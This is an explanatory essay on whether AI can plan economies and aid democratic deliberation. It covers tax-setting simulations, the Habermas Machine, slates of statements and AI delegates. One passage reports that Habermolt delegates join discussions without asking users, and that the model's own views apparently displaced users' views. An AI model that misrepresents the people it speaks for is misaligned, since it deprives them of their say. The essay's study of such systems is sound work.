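Economists were arguing about whether a government could plan a whole economy before there were computers to try it with. According to Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, Otto Neurath argued in Vienna after the First World War that the war had shown a government could plan a complex economy, and that money might even become unnecessary. Ludwig von Mises disagreed in a 1920 article, and *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) begins its history there.

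Mises argued that planners need market prices to compare projects. Suppose a planner can build either a tramway, which needs a lot of steel, or a bus depot, which needs a lot of labour. To choose between them, the planner has to know what else the steel and labour could be used for. In a market, the price of steel reflects what other buyers would pay for it. If the state owns all the steel and all the factories that use it, no buyers compete for it, so no genuine price forms. The planner can count tonnes and hours but has no common unit for comparing them.

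Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices itself. It would raise the price of goods that ran short and lower the price of those that piled up, and state managers would respond to those prices much as private firms do. Lange saw the market as a primitive computer that better ones would soon replace, if the quotation in Mises Wire's *AI Lacks the Entrepreneurial Intelligence to Plan an Economy* is accurate.

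Friedrich Hayek replied with the 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society", which moved the argument from prices to knowledge. Much of what matters to an economy is what Hayek called "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which lorry is about to make a journey half empty. The people who have this knowledge often can't put it into words, and it goes out of date quickly. Hayek thought no central body could ever collect it, but prices let people act on it anyway. The economist Daron Acemoglu, writing for Project Syndicate in 2023, retells Hayek's example of tin. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. Acemoglu adds that for Hayek the market also discovers and produces new information.

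In the early 1970s, Chile's socialist government invited the British cybernetician Stafford Beer to help design Project Cybersyn, a computerised planning system. Factories would send production data to a central network, and planners would follow the economy on screens in an operations room. A military coup overthrew the government in 1973, before Cybersyn had the years of ordinary operation needed to test whether Beer's hopes or Hayek's doubts were justified. FEE's *Could Artificial Intelligence Finally Make Central Planning Work?* (2026), from a free-market think tank, treats the project as a warning that data alone cannot replace a market, but such a short trial is weak evidence for that conclusion.

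### What more computing power answers

AI has revived the idea of central planning. APG's *AI and the upside-down world* (September 2026) reported that the Financial Times columnist Martin Sandbu had asked whether AI removes the main argument against it. Sandbu imagines an AI with access to every transaction that our devices record, and concludes that such an AI "would surely bury Hayek".

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) gives a more careful version. Its mathematical model has a headquarters and several local managers, like a café chain and its branches. Both sides can put effort into the business, for example by learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and both put in more when they control the assets that make that effort worthwhile. If managers can't pass on their local knowledge, the business does better when they own their branches, which matches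 Hayek's conclusion.

AI changes the result in two ways. It turns local knowledge into data that can travel, and it lets headquarters process more of that data. Once knowledge can travel, central ownership is sure to produce more whenever

$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

Here N is the number of branches and K is the number that the head office can track. Coordination multiplies the value of effort by λ, and α is the share of the original value that a manager could realise alone. With ten bus depots and an α of 0.2, if the head office can track only five depots, coordination has to make effort about 2.5 times as productive before the formula guarantees that centralising is worthwhile. If an AI lets the head office track all ten, 1.24 times is enough.

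Retailers began planning centrally by computer long before modern AI. In the 1980s a headquarters system at Mrs. Fields Cookies sent each shop instructions on when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 its software was generating each store's replenishment orders. These cases show that a centre can use much of what Hayek thought only the person on the spot could know. But Walmart buys from suppliers at market prices and loses money if it stocks the wrong things, so its planning depends on the prices that Mises said a socialist planner would lack.

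The economist Saifedean Ammous argues in Property and Freedom Society's *Ammous Debunking the AI Can Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem Nonsense* (2026) that the socialist calculation problem was always the absence of property rights, so an answer to Hayek does not answer Mises. Martinelli's *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* (2024) makes the related argument that entrepreneurs drive the allocation of resources in a market, and that a planner would abolish them without being able to recreate them. Minton, in *The Hayekian knowledge problem is epistemic, not computational*, argues that even a superhuman AI could not plan centrally, because some of the information it would need comes into existence only through the market process it would replace.

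Minton's argument is stronger for some kinds of information than for others. Nobody knows what residents would pay for a night bus that has never run, but an AI could guess from data on similar cities, and the council could run the bus for three months and count the passengers. Planners can therefore experiment too, but acting on the result is harder for them. A private owner whose night bus runs empty loses money every week and so has a strong reason to stop, while an official who championed the route may prefer to give it another year. Faster computers don't change this difference in incentives, although better rules for officials might.

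Computing power answers most of the objection that there is too much information for one mind to process, and part of the objection that local knowledge cannot reach the centre. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect people to keep an advantage for some time in rare cases with little data, and they think machines would sometimes have to decide locally too. A rover on Mars, for instance, has to make some decisions itself because a signal from Earth can take more than 20 minutes to arrive. Zou reaches a similar view from Hayek's side in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, arguing that AI substantially strengthens the case for some forms of planning but that Hayek's argument survives.

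Most governments do not want to replace the market. A treasury that sets an income tax, or a council that sets a bus fare, takes prices and private ownership as given and changes the incentives around them. It can use an AI planner without first answering Mises's objection to central planning. Researchers have mostly tested AI planners on smaller problems like these.

### A tax schedule learned in simulation

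The best-known test, from the software company Salesforce, is *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021). It simulates a small world in which four or ten workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. The more skilled workers earn more per house and soon specialise in buying materials and building, while the rest gather and sell materials. Each run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year an AI planner sets a tax rate for every income bracket, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares.

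Workers and planner both learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and gradually favours the actions that scored well. A worker's score rises with income and falls with effort, while the planner's score measures social welfare. Training both at once is unstable because each side's best move changes whenever the other learns something. Zheng and colleagues therefore exposed the workers to random taxes first and let the planner start optimising only after the workers had learned to cope with a wide range of rates.

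The main rival was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which derives the best tax rates from the distribution of incomes and from how strongly people's earnings respond to tax. In a very simple economy, where 100 workers each make a single choice about how much to work, the AI planner arrived at almost the same rates as the formula. This was a useful check, since economists already know the right answer there. In the house-building world the planner did better than the formula. On a utilitarian measure of welfare it gained 8 per cent with four workers and 2 per cent with ten. On a measure that multiplies equality by productivity, the gains were 12 and 8.6 per cent. (The first version of the work, *The AI Economist* (2020), had reported a 16 per cent better trade-off between equality and productivity.)

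Saez's formula did worse because it assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else, but in the simulation it did. When the rate on a high bracket rose, the best builder bought less wood and stone, so the gatherers' incomes fell even though none of them earned enough to pay that rate.

High-earning workers also learned to game the tax by bunching their income into some years and earning little in others, so that more of it fell into brackets with low rates. They did not do this under a stylised version of the progressive American schedule, so the planner's schedule probably encouraged it by taxing income between 39 and 160 coins at the highest rates and income between 160 and 510 at lower ones. The planner still scored higher on its welfare measure, but Zheng and colleagues write that they cannot give an intuitive explanation of schedules like this one. This is the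 kind of opacity that worried Danaher, because a treasury that adopted the schedule could publish every rate and still be unable to tell a worker on 100 coins why their next coin is taxed more than that of someone on 300.

The choice of welfare measure changed the ranking of the older taxes. Saez's schedule always beat the American one on the utilitarian measure, but the American one often won on equality times productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking assumes people respond only in the ways the model includes. Real taxpayers can emigrate, hide income or vote the government out. Zheng and colleagues said their results were not ready for use as real policy.

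### A rule that players voted for

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind tried to avoid choosing a welfare formula by training an AI to win votes. Their experiments used a four-player investment game. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10. Players privately decide how much to put into a common fund, the fund grows by 60 per cent, and a referee shares it out.

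If the referee gives everyone an equal share, a player gets back only 0.4 of a coin for each coin contributed, so people contribute less and rely on the others. A "libertarian" rule pays each player in proportion to their contribution, which removes the free riding but leaves the rich player far ahead. A "liberal egalitarian" rule pays players according to the fraction of their own coins they contribute. The poorer players like this, but the rich player then contributes less and the fund shrinks.

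The researchers recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to design a sharing rule that got as many of the imitators' votes as possible, tried it on new people, added the new data and repeated the process. In the final tests, each group played under two rules and voted on which to use in a last set of rounds, for real money. The AI's rule won 66.2 per cent of the votes against equal shares, 60.8 per cent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian one. Where the starting inequality was greatest, it did no better than the liberal egalitarian rule.

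Koster and colleagues also compared the AI with human referees. They trained 61 experienced players for about an hour to do the job and paid them for each vote they won. New players preferred the AI's rule by 63.3 per cent. It rewarded players for the share of their own coins they contributed, as liberal egalitarians would, but gave almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half.

A further test showed how much a planner's results depend on its model of human behaviour. The researchers trained a second planner in the same way, but with simulated players who sought only to maximise their own returns. Where endowments were unequal, it learned to neglect the rich player and pay mainly the three poorer ones. When real people played, the rich player soon stopped contributing, and everyone did worse, including the poorer players. Overall, 57.2 per cent of players preferred the original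 planner.

Using votes to set the objective still leaves choices to whoever designs the vote. The researchers decided that a majority should win, and that each person's vote should count the same however much they stood to lose. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained this way could favour a majority at a minority's expense, and suggest building protections for minorities into the formula, though someone would have to write those protections too. The players chose between two rules that others had given them, after half an hour of play. They authorised a rule for one game, and Koster and colleagues expressly deny that their results support "AI government". They want AI to help develop policies that elected representatives then decide whether to carry out.

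### Simulated citizens

The workers in the tax experiment were modeled as weighing only income and effort. More recent work replaces them with language models instructed to act like particular kinds of people. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave each of 100 simulated workers an occupation, an age and a set of opinions designed to fit American census data. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who regards higher taxes as a punishment for success. Another language model sets the tax rates and repeatedly adjusts them based on how the workers respond.

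After training, the planner's tax schedule raised the population's welfare score by 93 per cent compared with actual US federal rates. A brute-force search over nearby schedules raised it by 114 per cent. These gains are very large for a change in tax brackets, and the scoring explains at least some of them. Workers judged whether they were satisfied with their taxes, and the researchers set the penalty for dissatisfaction so that being one bracket out of line would halve a worker's utility. A planner could therefore raise the score a great deal by satisfying characters whose opinions the researchers had written. The simulation also included elections, and in a version with three workers, two kept voting each other into office and left the third about 25 per cent worse off.

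*TaxAgent* (2025) tested a similar planner and reported more equality with little loss of productivity. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) simulated the spread of opinions through a network of a billion agents, and found in a separate trust game that differences between individuals shrank as the population grew. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes AgentSociety, a platform on which researchers have simulated a universal basic income and a hurricane, which they could not test on a real town. It recommends using such simulations to generate hypotheses and rehearse field experiments.

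So far, the evidence on whether simulated people respond like real ones is discouraging. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested "digital twins", language models that had each been given one real person's answers to more than 500 questions. In 19 new studies, the people and their twins answered the same questions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748, almost the same as models given only a person's demographic details (0.746). Random answers scored 0.629. Across people, the correlation between the twins' answers and the humans' was about 0.20.

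Planners mostly need averages, but digital twins' errors about individuals don't cancel out well. Peng and colleagues calculated that the average answer from all the twins was about as accurate as the average from ten real people. Adding more twins does not help if they share the same bias. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns increased the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000, and the error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7. Their simulation came within about two points of real polls on much-polled questions such as approval of President Trump, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent ones. Newer models did not help. Morris and colleagues were writing for a polling company, which has an interest in the result, but the Pew Research Center has reached a similar conclusion. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith,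 2026) reports that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly and do especially badly for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that they also exaggerate the differences between groups and make some opinions look almost universal.

The failure on new questions is the most damaging for a planner, because an untried policy is a new question. Simulated respondents can also get each answer about right but misrepresent which attitudes go together, a problem that *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) examines. A council might learn correctly that half its residents want cheaper fares and half oppose higher taxes, but still be wrong about whether these are the same people. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) notes that researchers have not calibrated most of these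 simulators against real-world behaviour.

Some uses can tolerate these errors. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, has a tool called Echo that shows draft messages to AI personas before citizens see them. The agency's *Before It Goes Public* gives the example of a British poster from January 2021 that told people to stay at home. It showed women cleaning and teaching children while the only man sat on the sofa, and the public took it as a message about gender roles. If a persona spots a problem like that, officials can fix the message, and if it raises a false alarm, they lose a few minutes.

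Decisions with larger consequences need stronger safeguards. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that governments should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results, simulate people without their participation, or use simulations for which no one is accountable. It would be reasonable to demand participation even if the simulations were perfect, because predicting what people want does not give them a say, as Slater's Landru example illustrates.

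### Who sets the formula

Even a perfect forecast would complete only the second step of the planning loop. Suppose a government is choosing between two policies and knows exactly how each would affect a society of three people. Policy A gives them incomes of 10, 40 and 100, and Policy B gives them 30, 35 and 60. Total income is higher under A, but B is more equal and better for the poorest person.

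The economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a welfare function that covers a whole range of attitudes to this choice with one number, ε, which stands for aversion to inequality:

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{y_i^{\,1-\varepsilon}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

Here y is a person's income and n is the number of people. When ε is 1, the logarithm of income replaces the fraction. An easy way to read a policy's result is as the income that would be just as good as the policy if everyone had it.

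| Aversion to inequality (ε) | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 41.7 | A |
| 0.5 | 42.2 | 40.7 | A |
| 1 | 34.2 | 39.8 | B |
| 2 | 22.2 | 38.2 | B |

With no aversion to inequality (ε = 0), only total income counts, and A wins by 150 to 125. With logarithms (ε = 1), the product of incomes decides, and B wins by 63,000 to 40,000. The ranking switches when ε is about 0.6. The formula gives an extra pound 2^ε times as much weight if it goes to someone with half as much income, which is about one and a half times as much when ε is 0.6. For anyone who would give that pound more weight, the formula ranks B higher.

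Data can inform this judgement but can't settle it. Economists can use surveys or insurance purchases to estimate how quickly the benefit of extra money falls as people get richer, and they can calculate which ε would justify a country's existing taxes. These are facts about people's attitudes and past governments' decisions. People can accept all of them and still disagree about what to do, as Innerarity says of politics in general.

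If nobody else sets the value of ε, the engineers do. Zheng and colleagues' utilitarian measure divides each worker's utility by their income before tax, so a given amount of utility counts ten times as much for a worker earning 10 coins as for one earning 100. Karten and colleagues use the same weights. Researchers have to choose some weights, and these are reasonable for a research paper. In a finance ministry, choosing them would be a decision about redistribution, and on the democratic account of legitimacy that decision belongs to people whom voters can remove. An instrumentalist might give it to whoever knows best, but would first have to explain what there is to know about the right value of ε. The same question would arise if a superintelligent AI distributed a whole society's resources.

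Legislators don't have to agree on an exact figure. An AI could show them that A is better below 0.6 and B is better above it, and they could vote on whether the figure should be above or below 0.6. They should also ask whether other policies are possible. If a third policy could give the same people 25, 40 and 80, its total would be only 5 less than A's, and it would beat both A and B at 0.5, 1 and 2. A legislature that saw only A and B would argue bitterly about equality when it mostly didn't need to. So the planner's search for options may matter as much as the figure, and legislators need the power to ask for more options as well as to choose among them. To use that power well, they also need to find out what the citizens they represent would want.

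## How AI collects and merges citizens' opinions

Legislators who want to know what citizens think can hold a vote, run a poll or organise a discussion, but each method has a weakness. The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma between three democratic goals: including as many people as possible, giving them equal influence, and getting them to think carefully. A referendum includes everyone and counts their votes equally, but many voters give the question little thought. An online forum can hold a large and serious discussion, but organised groups and people with time to spare tend to dominate it. A citizens' assembly gives perhaps 50 to 200 randomly chosen people an equal say and time to study a question, but leaves out nearly everyone else. In *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?*, the organisation DemocracyNext puts the number of such assemblies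 worldwide at over 1,000, but these cover only a tiny share of public decisions.

The strongest argument for AI in democracy is that it could let large groups deliberate. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, point out that much of the expense of deliberation is the labour of facilitators, who have to draw people out, keep the discussion civil and digest what everyone has said. Language models can do some of each job, so adding a participant takes a little computing time instead of hours of somebody's work. Models can also translate, and help people who struggle to put their views in writing. Consultation can be slow as well as expensive. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, give the example of the United States revising its rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors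 and advocates worked through the trade-offs together and reached a widely praised result, but it took them 20 years.

Earlier tools, such as Polis, used simpler software. Polis participants submit short statements and vote on one another's, but cannot reply directly, which prevents most quarrels. The software groups people who vote alike and shows which statements win support across the groups. *Of the People, By the Algorithm* (Rymon, 2025) lists Taiwan, Singapore and Finland among the places that have used it. In a 2023 project called Collective Constitutional AI, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow, then trained a model on the principles with broad support. But Polis can find agreement only on statements that somebody has already written, and a vote records little of a person's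 reasoning.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to write its own statements. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people reasoning together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues developed and tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

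Suppose five residents are discussing whether to close Route 4. Each has five minutes to write down an opinion and the reasons for it in private. One language model reads all five opinions and drafts perhaps 32 possible group statements. A second model predicts how each resident would rank the drafts, based on what that resident wrote. The system then combines the five predicted rankings with a voting rule called the Schulze method and shows the residents the top-ranked drafts. Under this rule, near-identical drafts, such as three versions of "save Route 4", do not split the vote.

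The residents themselves now rank the drafts they have been shown, then criticize the winner. A hospital patient might write that the statement mentions the hospital only in passing. The machine uses these critiques to draft a new set of statements, runs another predicted election and asks the residents to rank the results. Finally, they choose between the original winner and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question, and the residents never talk to one another.

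The researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, and found that the predicted election contributed most to people's approval of the statements. The critiques also helped. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. To check whether they just preferred whatever they saw last, the researchers ran a further test with 245 people, comparing a version of the system that used the critiques with one that did not. People ranked the statements higher when the system used their critiques.

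Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and picking one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus for each statement the group liked best. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. It was usually longer, but people still endorsed it more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The machine did modestly better than amateurs who had no critique round, which is little evidence of how it would compare with professional facilitators. Speed may matter more, since the machine needed seconds and the mediators several minutes, and no human could do the same job for a thousand opinions.

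The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's percentage from the larger side's, so a group split four to one scores 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Another 372 people only read and rated one another's opinions, and their groups did not converge, so the mediation must have helped. But groups converged to a similar degree in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that much of the effect came from the procedure rather than the AI.

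The researchers repeated the experiment with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who discussed nine questions online in three weekly sessions in 2023. Agreement rose again. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39 to 51 per cent, while views on Brexit did not change. Unlike a real assembly, the sessions included no expert evidence, and no policy depended on the outcome. Later studies, such as *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), have reused the data for other purposes, which does not replicate the result.

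The larger gap in the evidence is how these systems perform in real political use. In their 2026 review, Tessler and colleagues still list as open questions whether people would take part in good faith when the political stakes are real, and whether they would keep trusting the AI during a political conflict. Enríquez and colleagues similarly say that the components work in carefully designed settings, which does not show that they work reliably elsewhere. It is also uncertain who would take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. If sceptics stayed away, an assembly could reach agreement more easily but represent the city less well.

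### Minority views and the single statement

In the small groups, the revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than the minority's share of the group, despite a common fear that a machine looking for agreement will smooth away unusual opinions. Tessler and colleagues used a model that turns text into numbers to place each statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree". The minority made up 29 per cent of the average divided group, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 in the revised one, after its members had complained. This measures only which way a statement leans, and a statement can lean towards the patients while leaving out the reason they care about most.

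Opinions from larger groups are harder to merge. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 American opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives, and asked the writers whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. Eighteen language models then summarised the opinions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the summaries scored up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI at representing people who believed they were in the minority. The larger gap is substantial, given that the best and worst models differed by only 0.07 in overall quality. The exact figures are uncertain because a specially trained program did the scoring, and its scores correlated only moderately with people's own (about 0.48). Summaries improved as the models read more opinions, but only up to about 100, so a council with 2,000 letters cannot assume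 that those beyond the first 100 improved the summary much.

The predicted election may work worst for people who already have trouble being heard. Tessler and colleagues note in their review that language models may be less accurate about people who write in non-standard English, so the machine might misjudge which drafts they would like. Ranking also ignores how strongly people feel, though this stops participants from gaining influence by exaggerating.

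*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that produces a short list, or slate, of statements instead of a single statement. The statements may contradict one another, and each represents an equal share of the participants. The method uses a language model to predict how well a given statement would represent a given person, and to write a statement that a given number of people would rate as highly as possible.

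With 100 residents and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. The model first writes the statement with the highest possible score, where a statement's score is the lowest rating it would get from the 20 people who like it best. The method assigns those 20 people to that statement, then repeats the process with the remaining residents until everyone has a statement.

Fish and colleagues prove that the resulting slate satisfies a condition they call balanced justified representation. Let n be the number of people and k the number of statements. Write u for how well a statement represents person i, and ω(i) for the statement assigned to that person. The condition rules out any group S, alternative statement α and rating θ for which

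$$|S|\ge \frac{n}{k},\qquad u_i(\alpha)\ge\theta \;\text{ and }\; u_i(\omega(i))<\theta \;\text{ for every } i \text{ in } S$$

In the example, no 20 residents can all rate some unwritten statement at 4 out of 5 or better while each of them has been assigned a statement they rate below 4. Suppose such a group existed. Just before the method first set aside one of its members, all 20 were still available, so the model could have written the statement they all rate at 4 or more. Whatever it wrote instead must have done at least as well, so everyone assigned to it, including that first member, rated it at 4 or more. This contradicts the assumption.

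The guarantee is stronger for large groups than for small ones. If 60 residents would all rate a statement at 4, no more than 19 of them can end up with one they rate lower. If exactly 20 would, the guarantee only ensures that at least one of them gets a statement they rate 4 or higher, and a group of 19 has no protection. The council can protect smaller groups by asking for more statements, but then it has more to read.

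In a trial on abortion policy, Fish and colleagues used 100 Americans' opinions to write five statements, then assigned a new sample of 100 people to them, 20 to each statement. Of these, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The proof behind the method's guarantee assumes that the language model never makes a mistake. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) extends the proof to models that do. As errors grow, the guarantee protects only groups that are larger or whose members are worse off, so smaller groups lose protection first.

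Boehmer and colleagues also show why proportion matters. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, a slate with one statement for each represents everybody but makes the city look evenly split. Their slate would give the majority nine-tenths of the space. A proportional slate therefore shows the disagreement accurately, but somebody still has to decide what to do about it.

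### Who writes the ballot

A mediator can influence the outcome even if everyone votes freely and the computer counts every vote correctly. Suppose three councillors must choose between closing Route 4 (A), closing Route 9 (B) and running both half as often (C). The first councillor prefers A to B and B to C. The second prefers B to C and C to A, and the third prefers C to A and A to B.

In a straight vote between two options, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each time by two votes to one. The majority's preferences go round in a circle, which is known as Condorcet's paradox after the eighteenth-century French mathematician. If the council votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the order decides everything:

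| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |

The option that enters the voting last always wins. A chair who knows the councillors' preferences can therefore get any result by choosing the order, without persuading or deceiving anybody, which is known as agenda control. Ranking all three options at once removes the order but doesn't produce a winner. The Schulze method can often resolve a circle by comparing the sizes of the majorities, but here they are all the same, so the result is a tie and depends on the tie-break rule.

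Majority preferences do not form circles like this when the options lie along a single scale, such as fares from one pound to three, and everyone prefers options closer to their own ideal. But even then, leaving out an option can change the result. Fish and colleagues give the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, which offered only the status quo or a clean break with the European Union, so voters could not choose anything in between, however popular it might have been.

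The Habermas Machine has this kind of power because it writes the options. Tessler and colleagues say in their review that the 2024 version had no special mechanism to make its drafts cover the range of opinion, and only avoided proposing the same draft twice. If no draft mentions a hospital shuttle, five residents can rank the drafts freely and still never get to vote on a shuttle. The critique round helps because a resident can ask for the shuttle, but the machine controls how the new drafts respond and which ones residents see.

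People can use the same power through the design of a platform. During the Yellow Vest protests in France in 2019, the government and the protesters each ran a national consultation on software from the same company, Cap Collectif. As Rymon describes, the government's version limited discussion to four themes, gave people no way to debate proposals and didn't show which were popular. The protesters' version had eight themes, let people argue and vote, and ranked the proposals by support. Even a perfectly neutral AI summary of either consultation would have reflected its organisers' choices.

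The way a large group is divided can also affect the outcome. Tessler and colleagues suggest that 1,000 residents could deliberate at 100 virtual tables of ten, with the machine finding common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. This would let residents check the statement at every level. But suppose nine residents sit at three tables of three, and five want to keep Route 4 while four want to keep Route 9. If two Route 9 supporters sit at one table and two at another, they have a majority at both, and Route 9 wins by two tables to one. A mediator that looks for compromise instead of counting majorities would reduce this effect, but whoever assigned the seats could still tilt the result.

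A city could limit agenda control by letting residents add their own options, publishing the drafts the machine rejected and assigning tables at random. It could also run the machine several times on the same opinions. If one run recommends a shuttle and the next recommends cutting both services, the council should not treat either as the will of the residents.

### When an AI votes for a person

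The Habermas Machine predicts how people would vote and then lets them vote. A more ambitious proposal, similar to Hidalgo's personal bots, is for an AI delegate to take part in a person's place. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public website where people can try this. A delegate interviews its user, keeps notes on the answers and regularly checks for new discussions. If it assesses that it has enough information about the user's views, it joins a discussion without asking the user, writes an opinion, ranks the proposed group statements and may add one of its own. Users can correct anything the delegate has written, and a weekly email points them to something they may want to review.

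An AI delegate could speak for a nurse who works nights and will never attend a consultation on bus routes. People already let elected representatives speak for them. After listening to the nurse for an hour, the delegate might know more about the nurse's views than a councillor does, but it might not represent them accurately.

Opinions that AI delegates wrote unprompted were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic (0.745 against 0.649 on a similarity measure where 1 means the same). This comparison is rough because only 33 of the opinions came from topic interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 unprompted opinions began with the same words, although nearly all the delegates had substantial notes on their users. Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the language model's own view was replacing the user's.

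Other evidence suggests that models predict individuals poorly. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested whether general-purpose models could use a person's written opinion to predict how that person would rate a summary. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings never exceeded 0.4. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested did no better. AI delegates may also behave differently from people in groups. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) reran 100 group discussions of a logic puzzle, replacing each person with an AI agent that started from that person's answer. In the comparisons designed to be fairest, the AI groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups had. The gap might be different for political questions, which may not have a right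 answer as a logic puzzle does. Still, a council that relied on delegates could easily mistake the models' tendency to agree for agreement among the public.

Corrections could fix some of this if people made them, but of 91 users whose delegates had submitted an opinion through the website's own system, only eight had ever revised one. The figures don't show whether the others were satisfied or never looked. When users did correct their delegate's notes, its earlier contributions stayed the same. The website also fills gaps in the voting by placing each new statement in the middle of every existing delegate's ranking until that delegate next checks in, so the result temporarily includes preferences that neither the user nor the delegate has expressed.

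Better models will probably reduce the errors, but as Slater's example of the office assistant illustrates, predicting someone's vote perfectly does not give a delegate permission to cast it. Defenders can reply that users do give permission, as people do when they appoint a proxy. That reply is good for a user who chose the delegate, knows which discussions it has joined and can overrule it before the result counts, but much weaker for one who signed up a year ago and has not checked on it since.

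It would be safer to use predictions to decide what to ask people. A delegate could tell the nurse that the council is about to vote on Route 9, say how it predicts the nurse would vote, and ask for a yes or no. The nurse would then decide the vote, but answering takes time, so this would not scale as far as Low and colleagues hope.

### Agreement without argument

Some critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that the Habermas Machine is based on a misreading of Habermas, who did not think people should organise deliberation around reaching consensus. It also describes Palomo Hernández's argument, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, that choosing what to optimise builds a particular idea of democracy into the software. A system optimised for approval favours wording that people can accept, which does not necessarily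 help them find out who is right.

A statement that everyone accepts may also be too vague to be useful. Every resident might approve of "The city should value both efficiency and access", for example, but it wouldn't help the council decide anything. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement and had two language models judge the results. The website's own method produced the statements that delegates were most likely to recognise as their own, but one judge gave them 2.2 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. Statements from a model told to be specific scored 3.9, but the same judge found that they represented the delegates less well.

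Enríquez and colleagues usefully distinguish discovering consensus from generating it. Software discovers consensus when it shows commuters and patients that both groups had already proposed a shuttle. It generates consensus when it writes a compromise that nobody had proposed and collects approval for it. They worry that generated consensus could replace the reasoning and mutual understanding that make an agreement worth having. But human mediators often write compromises too, and a good one can end a dispute that neither side knew how to settle. It seems reasonable to let a machine propose a compromise as long as people can see that it is new, argue about it, and reject it.

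Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground need not mean full agreement. The machine could produce a statement that residents all want patients to reach morning appointments but disagree about whether a shuttle would be reliable enough. The council would then know what to investigate, and people with a mandate would still make the decision. Tessler and colleagues describe the machine's statements as proposals for further discussion, not binding policy.

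They also concede that keeping participants apart has a drawback. People may write more frankly in private, where nobody can shout them down, but they have less chance to build the trust that a compromise may need later. In surveys after the experiments, participants often said they had learned about other views and rarely felt pressured to adopt one. Yet in about 60 per cent of rounds they reported that their own view had not changed, so the machine often succeeded by finding wording that people could accept without being persuaded.

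Conversations with AI may not easily replace contact with other citizens. In deliberative polls, people discuss an issue in small groups after reading balanced material. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared the results of earlier polls of this kind with those of conversations between 4,088 Americans and language models. The polls had narrowed the gap between the political parties' supporters. The conversations with AI changed people's opinions on a wide range of topics, but there was no evidence that they narrowed that gap.

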